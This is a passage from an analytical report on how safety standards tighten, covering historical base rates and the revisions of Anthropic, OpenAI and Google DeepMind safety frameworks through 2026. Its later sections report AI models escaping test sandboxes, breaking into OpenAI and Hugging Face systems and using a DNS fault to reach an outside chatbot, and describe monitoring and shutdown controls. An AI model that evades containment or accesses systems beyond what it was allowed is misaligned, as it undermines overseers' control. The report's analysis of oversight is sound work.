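Fourteen of these twenty changes happened without a disaster, or twelve if we count vinyl chloride and Three Mile Island as disasters. That is 60 to 70%, but the figure is worthless as an estimate of how often tightening happens without a disaster. The table includes only cases where a rule tightened, and anyone who looks for tightening without a disaster will find examples. A historian of accidents could list twenty changes that followed shipwrecks and explosions and get a share close to zero.

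The larger gap is the industries that had no disaster and did not tighten their standards. Few people write the history of a rule that stayed the same for forty years in a trade that had no accidents. In the invented example, these cases would make up 171 of the 200 hazards, and the table includes none of them. Without them, we cannot work out how likely an industry is to tighten its standards when it has had no disaster, however many cases of tightening we add.

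The lags have a similar problem. A hazard that still has no rule has no lag to report, so the average wait must be longer than the finished cases suggest. Combustible dust explosions, for example, have no row because OSHA never completed a rule on them.

In the table, delay is much more common than repeal, and only the recombinant DNA rules were mostly loosened. That may be because people forget rules that disappear. OSHA's mass update of its chemical limits would have tightened about 420 of them, according to an advocacy group's account reported by ISHN, but a court struck it down. If the court had upheld it, the update would probably be a famous example of fast tightening without a disaster.

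One sound counterexample in the table is still enough to disprove the saying in its strict form, but the table cannot show whether counterexamples are common.

### A random sample of risks

A proper count would start from a list of hazards compiled without regard to what later happened to their rules. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) came closest to this in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*. They wanted to know whether Europe or the United States regulated risks more strictly, and distrusted earlier answers because scholars had picked their own cases.

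They searched for every study since 1970 in which people in the United States or Europe had ranked risks or said how they perceived them. They collected 11,992 risks from 403 lists, then removed those from other regions, merged duplicates and dropped a few that no government could regulate, such as a friend not appreciating a gift. That left 2,878 risks, from which they drew 100 at random. Of the 100, 17 were risks at work, 13 were from transport and eight were from recreation.

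Two of the researchers then looked up the laws on each risk and separately scored every year from 1970 to 2004. A year scored +1 if the European rules were stricter, −1 if the American rules were stricter, and 0 if they were equally strict or the researchers could not tell. When the two disagreed, they discussed it and agreed on one score. They also rated their confidence in each score so that they could give less weight to the doubtful ones.

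Neither side was stricter overall. The confidence-weighted average was 0.04, slightly towards Europe but not distinguishable from zero. Europe became slightly stricter by comparison after about 1990, but by 2004 its lead was still less than 0.1. Trends varied widely between individual risks.

| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Risks out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| One side stricter throughout | 20 |
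| Europe became stricter relative to the United States | 21 |
| The United States became stricter relative to Europe | 14 |
| Back and forth, or some other complex pattern | 12 |

For 12 of the 33 risks in the top row, the researchers found no regulation on either side and scored a tie by default.

In the random sample, only five risks out of 100 had switched from stricter American rules to stricter European ones. This contradicts a well-known account, described in an article in The Regulatory Review, that American rules were usually stricter until around 1990 and European rules were usually stricter afterward. The article's examples of early American strictness include ozone-depleting chemicals, car emissions and the approval of new drugs, all of which are also in the table of twenty cases. The political scientist David Vogel made the same argument at length in a 2012 book, *The Politics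 of Precaution*.

Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013) compared Vogel's case studies with their own in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, and found that the two sets agreed on every risk they had in common except mad cow disease. Vogel got his cases right, but he mistakenly generalised from ones that stood out. It is just as easy to make that mistake about disasters.

Vogel replied that he was writing only about important risks that businesses cause. Wiener and colleagues rechecked their sample and judged that businesses caused at least 80 of the 100 risks, directly or indirectly. All five reversals were among those 80, so the proportion rose only from 5% to 6%. Their answer on importance was less convincing. Their study gave every risk the same weight. They responded partly by naming some very large risks, such as tobacco and fine particles in the air, where American rules had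 been stricter since 1990, but this was again choosing cases by hand. Their better argument was that the few risks that had shifted towards Europe would have to matter many times more than the rest for Vogel's claim to hold.

The sample's main weakness for our purposes is that Hammitt and colleagues did not code what triggered each change. They also did not code when people became aware of a risk, how much stricter one set of rules was than the other, or whether anyone complied. Wiener and colleagues concluded that specific crises and the public's response to them mattered more than any national style of regulation, but they based this on their hand-picked case studies, not the random sample.

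The scores are also relative, so they would not change if Europe and the United States both tightened a rule in the same year. The 33 risks with equal scores may therefore include many for which the rules became much stricter on both sides.

We can still estimate a very rough rate. For 47 of the 100 risks, the ranking of the two sides changed at least once in 35 years, so at least one side must have changed its rules, unless the scores were wrong. If the chance of such a change was the same every year, it was about 1.8% a year per risk. That figure leaves out every tightening that didn't change the ranking, but it includes changes that followed disasters and changes in which one side loosened its rules. The rate of tightening without a disaster could therefore be higher or lower, so I would use this figure only for a sense of scale.

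By 2013 Wiener and colleagues were studying a smaller representative sample of 30 risks in more depth. If researchers recorded what prompted each change in a sample like that, they would learn more about the two rates than from any number of famous cases.

### Collections of warnings

People who study early warnings have usually chosen cases in which the warnings were ignored. In 2001 the European Environment Agency, an EU body, published *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of 14 case studies. A second volume followed in 2013 with 20 more, according to PreventionWeb's *The cost of ignoring the warning signs*. In all 14 of the original cases, warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. The editors chose those cases to show what happens when people ignore a scientific warning, so they aren't evidence that such a warning is never enough.

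The history of lead in petrol can support both views. The 2013 volume treats it as a late lesson, while the table of twenty cases lists it as a tightening without a disaster. Both descriptions are accurate, because the cut was large but came very late.

The agency also looked for the opposite error, in which regulators act on a danger that turns out not to exist. For the first volume, the editors asked industry representatives for examples but received no suitable ones. For the second, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts for *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, and found 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if an authority had regulated the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk was absent.

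Only four of the 88 cases passed. Of the other 84, Hansen and Tickner judged that 28 were real risks and 32 were still undecided. In 11, no authority had regulated. In seven, critics had looked at only part of the danger, and in six, reducing one risk increased another.

The four false alarms were a US warning label on saccharin, US reluctance to approve food irradiation, a 1976 campaign to vaccinate all Americans against swine flu, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a blight returned. Only saccharin and irradiation involved safety standards in the sense used here. The saccharin label is a clear example of a standard tightening in response to a scientific warning. The government required it in 1977 after researchers found that the sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats, and dropped it after scientists concluded that the mechanism in rats did not apply to people.

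Hansen and Tickner's count is too weak to support their conclusion that fear of false alarms is "misplaced". The 88 cases are published complaints, not a sample of precautionary rules, and an undecided case may turn out to be a false alarm. If we count only the 28 real risks and the four false alarms, one in eight was a false alarm. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

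The sociologist Allan Mazur found a much higher proportion of false alarms. Resources' review of his book *True Warnings and False Alarms* reports that he re-examined 31 public alarms about health from 1948 to 1971 and judged 18 valid and 13 (42%) mistaken. Mazur counted warnings whether or not any regulator had acted on them, which partly explains the difference. He took his cases from a list that Edward Lawless published in 1977, before the evidence on many of them had settled, which kept him from choosing cases by how they turned out. But Lawless started from alarms that reached the news, so hazards that nobody publicised are missing here too.

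Mazur noticed that valid warnings more often came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from a government official or a campaign group. The amount of news coverage made no difference to whether a warning was valid.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, collected case studies of standards that protect the public, with AI in mind. In 2023 he offered to pay $75 an hour or more for them, normally for up to 50 hours each. He received several dozen and later published a list of about 40. The subjects include nuclear inspections, bank stress tests, crash ratings and the precautions that NASA took in case Apollo 11 brought back living organisms from the Moon.

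Karnofsky asked for failures as well as successes, and suggested the credit ratings that had misjudged the safety of bonds. But because the studies were about standards, even failed ones, hardly any could deal with a hazard for which nobody wrote a standard. Contributors proposed their own topics, and Karnofsky preferred high-stakes standards with demanding audits. Six of the studies are about nuclear technology, and two cover the same family of international banking rules. This was a sensible way to learn how standards work, which was his purpose, but it was never meant to produce a rate, and he published the list without an overall analysis.

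### From a yearly rate to a forecast

OSHA's limits on chemicals in workplace air come closer to giving a rate, because the full list includes chemicals that got no attention. The agency has limits for fewer than 500 chemicals. PCI Magazine's *OSHA Launches Dialogue on Chemical Exposure in the Workplace* reported that 95% of them had not changed since 1971. According to ISHN, David Michaels, then head of OSHA, said the agency had set or updated limits for only about 30 chemicals since then. Thirty changes to 500 limits in a little over four decades is about 0.14% of limits a year, or one in 700.

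Counting the 420 limits that the court struck down would multiply the number of changes by fifteen. The rate also depends on the period. Of the 58 significant standards that GAO examined, OSHA issued 47 in the 1980s and 1990s (about two and a half a year) and 11 afterwards (about one a year), according to Littler's *Senate Hearing Examines Problems with Pace of OSHA Rulemaking*.

If the chance of tightening stays at 5% each year, the chance of no tightening in three years is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%, so the chance of at least one is about 14%. In general, if the yearly chance is a constant r, the chance of at least one tightening in n years is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

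The next table applies this formula to several reference classes, meaning sets of past cases a forecaster might choose for comparison. The figure for web certificates covers the 14 years from 2013 to 2026. A shorter maximum lifetime took effect in four of those years.

| Reference class | Yearly rate | Chance within 3 years | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA's chemical limits since 1971 | 0.14% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
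| Changes of ranking in the random sample of risks | 1.8% | 5% | 17% |
| Invented example | 5% | 14% | 40% |
| Web certificate lifetimes | 29% | 64% | 97% |

The three-year forecast ranges from less than 1% to nearly two-thirds, depending on the row. Anyone forecasting what AI companies will do would have to decide which row those companies most resemble, and that decision would affect the answer far more than careful arithmetic.

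The rows also count different kinds of change. OSHA has to defend every new limit in court, while the certificate rules tighten in small steps that software can handle. The rate is also higher when minor changes count as tightening, as with the small, self-scored gains that Nohrstedt and colleagues recorded in most countries. But their study has an advantage over the collections of cases because it started with countries instead of reforms, so it included countries where nothing changed.

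The rate probably isn't constant. If change comes in bursts, as Baumgartner and Jones expect, a long-run average will be too high for most years and much too low for a few. Forecasters also sometimes have better information than an average. The next cut in certificate lifetimes is already scheduled for March 2027, so a 29% chance would be much too low.

Having few recorded tightenings adds more uncertainty. Suppose an industry had major tightenings in two of 40 years. The observed rate would be 5% a year, but the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.6% to 17%. The forecast chance of a major tightening within three years could then be anywhere from 2% to 43%, even if this was the right industry to study.

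## How have frontier AI safety frameworks changed since 2023?

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, and by March 2026 eleven other companies had one, as Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic has revised its framework eight times, weakening some of its promises about future models while strengthening the safeguards it uses today. OpenAI made its rules for training models much stricter in 2026, after its models broke out of a test environment, but it made most of these changes outside its framework.

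### Anthropic's policy up to 2025

The first version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the containment levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 covered models that could substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe through misuse or that showed early signs of acting on their own. Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, also published in autumn 2023, recommended much the same approach to all companies, including readiness to pause.

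The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes most of the later revisions. The table below lists only the main changes, and how they are sorted is a matter of judgement.

| Version | Stricter | Looser | Mainly reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; written reports on capabilities and safeguards | Full tests every six months instead of three; no fixed safety margin; ability to copy itself no longer triggers ASL-3 | "ASL" now means a set of safeguards, not a class of model |
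| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Research threshold split in two |
| 2.2, May 2025 | – | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | – |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Regular risk reports; public roadmap; new sabotage category | No implied promise to pause; stronger security becomes a recommendation to the industry | – |
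| 3.1, April 2026 | – | – | Research threshold defined more exactly; freedom to pause stated |
| 3.2, April 2026 | An outside trust can request external reviews and must approve the reviewers | – | – |
| 3.3, May 2026 | – | – | Threshold for new biological and chemical weapons redefined |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Public must be told when a report has redactions | Fewer staff see unredacted reports; research threshold narrowed | – |

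Only version 3.2 is stricter throughout, and only version 2.2 is looser throughout, so the number of new versions is a misleading measure of progress.

Some of the loosening followed failures to comply. In 2024 Anthropic listed the ways it had fallen short of its first policy (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late, some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and the tests in one area had not been designed to show the required safety margin. Version 2.0 of the policy then doubled the time between tests and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic said that the three-month schedule had led to rushed tests and that nobody yet knew how to calculate a reliable margin. Both explanations are plausible, and the lapses were small. But a company that writes its own rules can respond to a breach by changing the rule, and outsiders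 can rarely tell whether the rule was bad or just inconvenient.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on May 14, 2025, did not require ASL-3 security to withstand employees with sophisticated means of stealing a model. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it deployed with ASL-3 safeguards. The company argued that the main danger was many people getting weapons advice from an unguarded model. It said they were more likely to do this by tricking the model than by stealing its weights, and that few employees were capable of such a theft anyway. This argument is reasonable for biological weapons, though the timing invites suspicion.

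### The safeguards that Anthropic switched on

The ASL-3 safeguards changed Anthropic's practices. The company added classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check conversations and block dangerous help with weapons. It also tightened control over access to Opus 4's weights and limited how quickly data could leave the systems that held them. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need these safeguards, but it could no longer rule that out.

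A company adopted costly safeguards in response to a test result, without an accident, 20 months after it had promised them. The if-then commitment worked as intended, but the standard itself did not tighten.

By early 2026, Anthropic's models were also approaching another threshold, the ability to fully do the job of an entry-level researcher working remotely at the company. If a model reached it, Anthropic had to make a detailed case that it had addressed the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On February 10, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its framework removed the threshold.

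### What version 3.0 removed and added

Anthropic had publicly said that it would not train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of its safety framework dropped this statement. According to Williams and Freund of the research institute GovAI, the framework also now specifies safeguards only one capability level ahead instead of two.

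Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces a single list of promises with two columns, one for what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors and one for what it thinks every leading developer should do. The columns differ most for AI that could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic recommends that developers of such systems protect their weights against even the best-equipped governments, roughly level 4 of 5 on a security scale from the research organisation RAND. It does not promise to reach level 4 itself, but it does promise ambitious security research, detailed logs of its AI development and systematic tests of its models' behaviour.

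Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and promised to maintain ASL-3 or better for models that could help with biological or chemical weapons. It also added several duties:

- Every three to six months it must publish a risk report, which assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify it. The report must also cover models used only inside the company if they pose significant extra risks.
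- It must keep a public roadmap of safety goals and report whether it meets them. The goals are not binding.
- If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it must make a significant effort to match it.

Anthropic has also kept a conditional promise to delay. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building what it calls a highly capable model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, it must delay until its own are as good. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition holds.

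Anthropic has kept to the new routine so far. Its *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August, six months after the first, and includes notes on unreleased models. One roadmap goal was to build an internal system that finds ways around the company's biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders the company pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that it achieved this on October 6, almost three months early. This is some evidence that a nonbinding goal can get results, although Anthropic set the goal, judged it achievable and assessed its own success.

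### Was it a broken promise?

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was a collective action problem. If it paused and others did not, the companies with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Williams and Freund report a second reason. The old policy gave the company an incentive not to notice danger, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause.

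Critics answered that Anthropic had broken a promise. Whether it did depends partly on the version of the policy. The 2023 version allowed the company to relax its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the 2024 version widened this exception, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. The company therefore gave up most of its unconditional promise in October 2024, when few people noticed, and removed the rest in February 2026.

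Holden Karnofsky, who had collected the case studies of standards and later joined Anthropic, led the work on version 3.0. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he pointed out that the company had always been able to revise its policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if others did not share them. He also conceded that it had been easy to think Anthropic was binding itself irrevocably. Williams and Freund add that the company did not correct this impression.

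I think the critics have the better case on this point. A company benefits when employees, customers and legislators believe that it will stop if it has to, and a footnote does not undo that belief. Anthropic also acknowledged in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful rivals carried on, had not yet arisen when it withdrew the promise.

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the exception when the time came, or dropped it and explained why. They already doubted that Anthropic would have paused. They prefer dropping the promise to using the exception, which would have encouraged the company to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small even when it was not.

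They still see serious costs. The old promise made it embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, but if the company admits to high risk in a report and then justifies the release, that will attract much less attention. Other companies may copy the weaker promise without the reports. The company also assesses most of its own work, because outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits a significant amount of information. Version 3.2 eased this last problem a little by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a say in choosing Anthropic's directors, ask for more reviews.

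Most of these judgements concern what Anthropic would do when a dangerous capability arrived. The company had to make that decision sooner than many people expected.

### The research threshold in November 2026

Anthropic has had the most trouble with the threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. Version 3.1 of its framework defined this threshold as a doubling of the rate at which AI capabilities improve, compared with the rate without much help from AI. Suppose developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two such years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Making researchers twice as productive would not be enough. Models could also cross the threshold by replacing all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost.

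Version 3.4 narrowed the threshold's definition in July. It no longer counts cases where AI greatly speeds up progress but other factors slow it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic excluded these cases because the threshold was meant to catch the start of a runaway acceleration.

Even with the narrower definition, Anthropic declared the threshold met on November 10, in a document for its stock market flotation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic based this on its overall pace and on the models it expected to build. A day earlier, the company had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold by itself. METR, a nonprofit that has been evaluating Anthropic's models since October, also found that they were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

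Version 2.2 would have required security against theft by governments for a model at the equivalent threshold, but by November 2026 this was only a recommendation. It is unclear whether the old rule would have applied yet, because Anthropic's finding was about its future models, not one it had already released. But the company wrote the stronger rule for this kind of case, which arose less than nine months after it dropped the rule.

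Anthropic then did more than its policy required. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The delay was mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend), according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models, and said it had used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

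Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström calculates that the 14-day policy would gain only 84 days if six more generations of models separate us from AI that nobody can control. He thinks a company that believes it may be endangering the world should stop, regardless of what its competitors do.

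In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He describes Anthropic's measures as first steps that the company hopes to formalise. They were not part of its safety framework at the start of December, when Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as the current policy.

The delay is evidence against the most cynical reading of version 3.0, because Anthropic gave up part of its lead a few months after it had stopped promising to do so. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay itself, and it can make the next one shorter without breaking any rule.

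### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It graded each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and acting autonomously. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk was medium or lower after safeguards, and could continue developing it only if the risk was high or lower.

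The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, kept only two grades, "High" and "Critical". It forbids the release of a model that reaches "High" until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For a model that reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model. These rules mostly reword the earlier ones. OpenAI also loosened the framework by no longer tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk and by allowing itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

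Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework postponed matching safeguards to capabilities. In February 2025 the company began doing so by recommending a level of security for each dangerous capability. But it addressed the recommendations to the whole industry, and warned that its own compliance might depend on what others did. In September 2025 it made the framework stricter by adding a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion, and by extending its safety reviews to models that it used widely inside the company for advanced AI research.

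By 2025 all three companies had reserved the right to do less if their competitors did less. Anthropic attracted the most criticism because it had promised the most and moved the exception from a footnote into the main text. The similar clauses support Anthropic's claim that the collective action problem is real, but they also let each company cite the others as its reason for not going further.

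### The pauses and incidents of 2026

In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into part of OpenAI's own research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing that summer, although Anthropic had accidentally given them internet access (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

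OpenAI and Anthropic took five main steps over the following months.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Reason the company gave | Type of trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 18 | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training, with stronger isolation and monitoring | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that its Astra model was a highly capable hacker | Near miss and scientific warning |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI stops training and testing its most capable models | A research model reached the internet | Near miss |
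| Late September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | Scientific warning |
| October 9 | Anthropic reports suspending live internet access in all its internal evaluations | Its models took unintended actions on real websites | Near miss |
| November 30 | Anthropic announces its training delay and 14-day wait | The need for better safety, with no incident behind it | Scientific warning, probably |

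The July break-in at Hugging Face fits the definition of a near miss fairly well, because nobody is known to have been hurt. OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot".

It is less certain that the incident caused the new rules. On August 7, OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI's framework already required safeguards while developing such a model, so the company would probably have tightened its practices somewhat even without the break-in.

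OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) helps to separate the two causes. The company paused much of its research immediately after the break-in. It then required monitoring of all training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, which is less advanced than Astra. Astra's hacking ability cannot explain a rule that covers weaker models. For Astra, OpenAI also required monitoring of every use with tools. The incident therefore seems to have widened the rules to cover weaker models, and the test results made them stricter for Astra.

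OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitored. If the system flags a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The system relies partly on the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, some of it from Anthropic, in which this reasoning did not always reflect a model's real aims.

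The new rules were tested in September, when a model working on a search exercise found a fault in the system that translates internet names into addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors noticed within 15 minutes, but staff did not stop the work until about two and a half hours later, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days and added two independent barriers. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central switch that stops a model's output within 35 seconds, counted from when someone decides to use it.

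The August rules did not keep every model off the internet, but they revealed the failure quickly. OpenAI now trains its frontier models offline and has its strongest models attack the barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists results including new routes to the internet and escapes from hardened virtual machines, which are simulated computers meant to trap a program.

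With GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast, nothing had gone wrong outside the company, but OpenAI still applied its standards to a commercially important product and accepted a delay. Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release, and quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that it fell short in alignment tests. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

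On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any large training run of this kind. OpenAI described full safety cases, like those Britain required of oil platforms after Piper Alpha, as an aspiration. By November it had adopted a more modest requirement that a model pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. The reviews cover the safeguards as well as the model.

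Frontier AI safety frameworks still lack the outside approval required for British oil platforms, where an operator needed a government regulator to accept its safety case. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group may check the decision, and a board committee oversees it.

Anthropic's November delay is the hardest step to classify. The company said that neither an incident nor a credible worry about one prompted it. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his first concern was how drastically fast AI had been advancing since about the summer, which would make the delay a response to a scientific warning. But there were also break-ins at two companies that summer, including Anthropic. These might well have led him to act sooner, even if they were not the official reason.

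The lags are very short compared with those in other industries. OpenAI announced new rules about six weeks after the July break-in and added barriers less than two weeks after the September one. The companies did not have to consult anyone or defend the rules in court. The oldest of these rules was less than four months old at the start of December, so it is too early to know whether they will last. Most of them appeared in announcements and technical posts. OpenAI said in August that it would revise its Preparedness Framework to bring them together, and at the end of September it was still working on a framework to codify its training practices.

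### Outside scores

Outside researchers have given the frameworks low marks. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues, scored all twelve against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern that process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practice from every framework would have scored only 52%.

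Nearly all the companies failed to put a number on how much risk they would accept, specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, or search systematically for risks that nobody had thought of. The researchers graded documents, not behaviour, so a low score does not prove that a company is dangerous. A young industry will also do badly on a scale based on aviation or nuclear power. Still, the gap between 35% and 52% means that even the best company could have improved considerably by copying its rivals.

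The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, grades companies more broadly. For the edition of its AI Safety Index published the same month, independent experts judged eight companies on 35 indicators, including their research, their treatment of whistleblowers and the harm done by their current products. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and no other company scored above a D.

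Both sets of scores predate version 3.0 and the events of 2026. If Anthropic were scored again on Stelling and colleagues' criteria, it would probably lose points for dropping its implied promise to pause and might gain points for its risk reports.

### What has become law

California was the first American state to turn parts of these frameworks into law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. The main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, according to TensorFeed's summary. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and regularly send it a summary of the risks from models they use internally. A company that breaks its framework can be fined up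 to $1 million per violation.

The act makes frameworks more binding but not stricter. It does not set a threshold for dangerous capabilities or require any particular safeguard. A company can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version within 30 days and explains the change.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also put their legal duties and their wider promises in separate documents. Anthropic has a compliance framework distinct from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond current law. This separation lets the companies change the more ambitious document without necessarily changing the one they rely on for legal compliance. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy might have been different if a regulator could have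 fined the company for departing from version 2.2.

New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's. The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, and will require companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

The European Union goes further. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Most of the leading developers have signed a code of practice on how to comply. Signatories must write a safety framework, define in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and continue developing or selling a model only if its risks stay within that level. The last requirement is close to the promise that Anthropic removed from its policy in February. Each signatory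 still decides what level of risk is acceptable, but it has to justify that decision to a regulator.

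## What does the historical record imply for AI safety frameworks?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all described their first safety frameworks as preliminary. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) defends this approach, which it calls early release and iteration. A nuclear regulator can quantify the risk from a limited set of ways to damage a reactor core, and a drug regulator can measure a medicine's effects on health indicators chosen in advance. Nobody can yet do the same for AI. To judge whether a future model would help someone make a biological weapon, a company would need to know which steps the model makes easier, for which weapons and for which people. It has no past incidents to study and cannot yet test the model. Karnofsky thinks mature answers could easily take decades, as they did in other industries.

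Karnofsky doesn't want to halt AI until then or leave it unrestricted. He would treat a framework like early software, which a company releases, tries out and fixes. He suggests that critics worry less about rigour and more about how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they settle the questions they listed as open. In December 2024 he thought companies were revising their frameworks too slowly. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

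### Revision in other industries

Rough early rules have some good precedents. The NIH wrote its DNA guidelines before anyone had tested the danger, and the AEC issued interim cooling criteria that it tightened two and a half years later. But the steamboat act of 1838 was also a rough first attempt, and Congress fixed it only 14 years later, after many more explosions. OSHA left most of its original standards unchanged for four decades. Neither Congress nor OSHA was required to review its rules.

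Where people planned for revision, the rules changed with new evidence, becoming stricter for CFCs and looser for recombinant DNA. Who could block a change also mattered. The countries outvoted under the Montreal Protocol could not stop a stricter rule, and neither could the certificate authorities that Apple overruled. An AI company revising its own framework decides whether to adopt stricter rules that it would then have to follow.

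Anthropic does well on Karnofsky's test of how often a company revises its framework, with eight revisions in less than three years. Yet it made its largest loosening, in version 3.0, while its models were becoming more capable, and its main reason was that competitors might not pause. It had not found that AI was less dangerous than it had feared. The NIH, by contrast, could cite experiments to justify loosening its rules. A better test of a framework would be whether each loosening rests on evidence that the hazard is smaller, and whether anyone outside the company has to agree. California law requires only that the company publish the change and explain it.

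Karnofsky expects governments to find iteration much harder, because every amendment to a law starts a new political fight and an agency's powers are difficult to take back. He suggests that legislators require broad features such as outside audits and leave the details to companies, or set up expert institutes that can advise but not enforce. Another option is a procedure like the Montreal Protocol's, which allowed later cuts without fresh ratification. The difficulty can also be useful, because a rule that is hard to revise is also hard to weaken. Anthropic, by contrast, could drop its implied promise to pause without a legislature's approval.

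The historical record gives reasonable support for publishing early, but much less for the hope that repeated revision will make a standard stricter when the people who must follow it also write it.

### Does AI meet the conditions for fast tightening?

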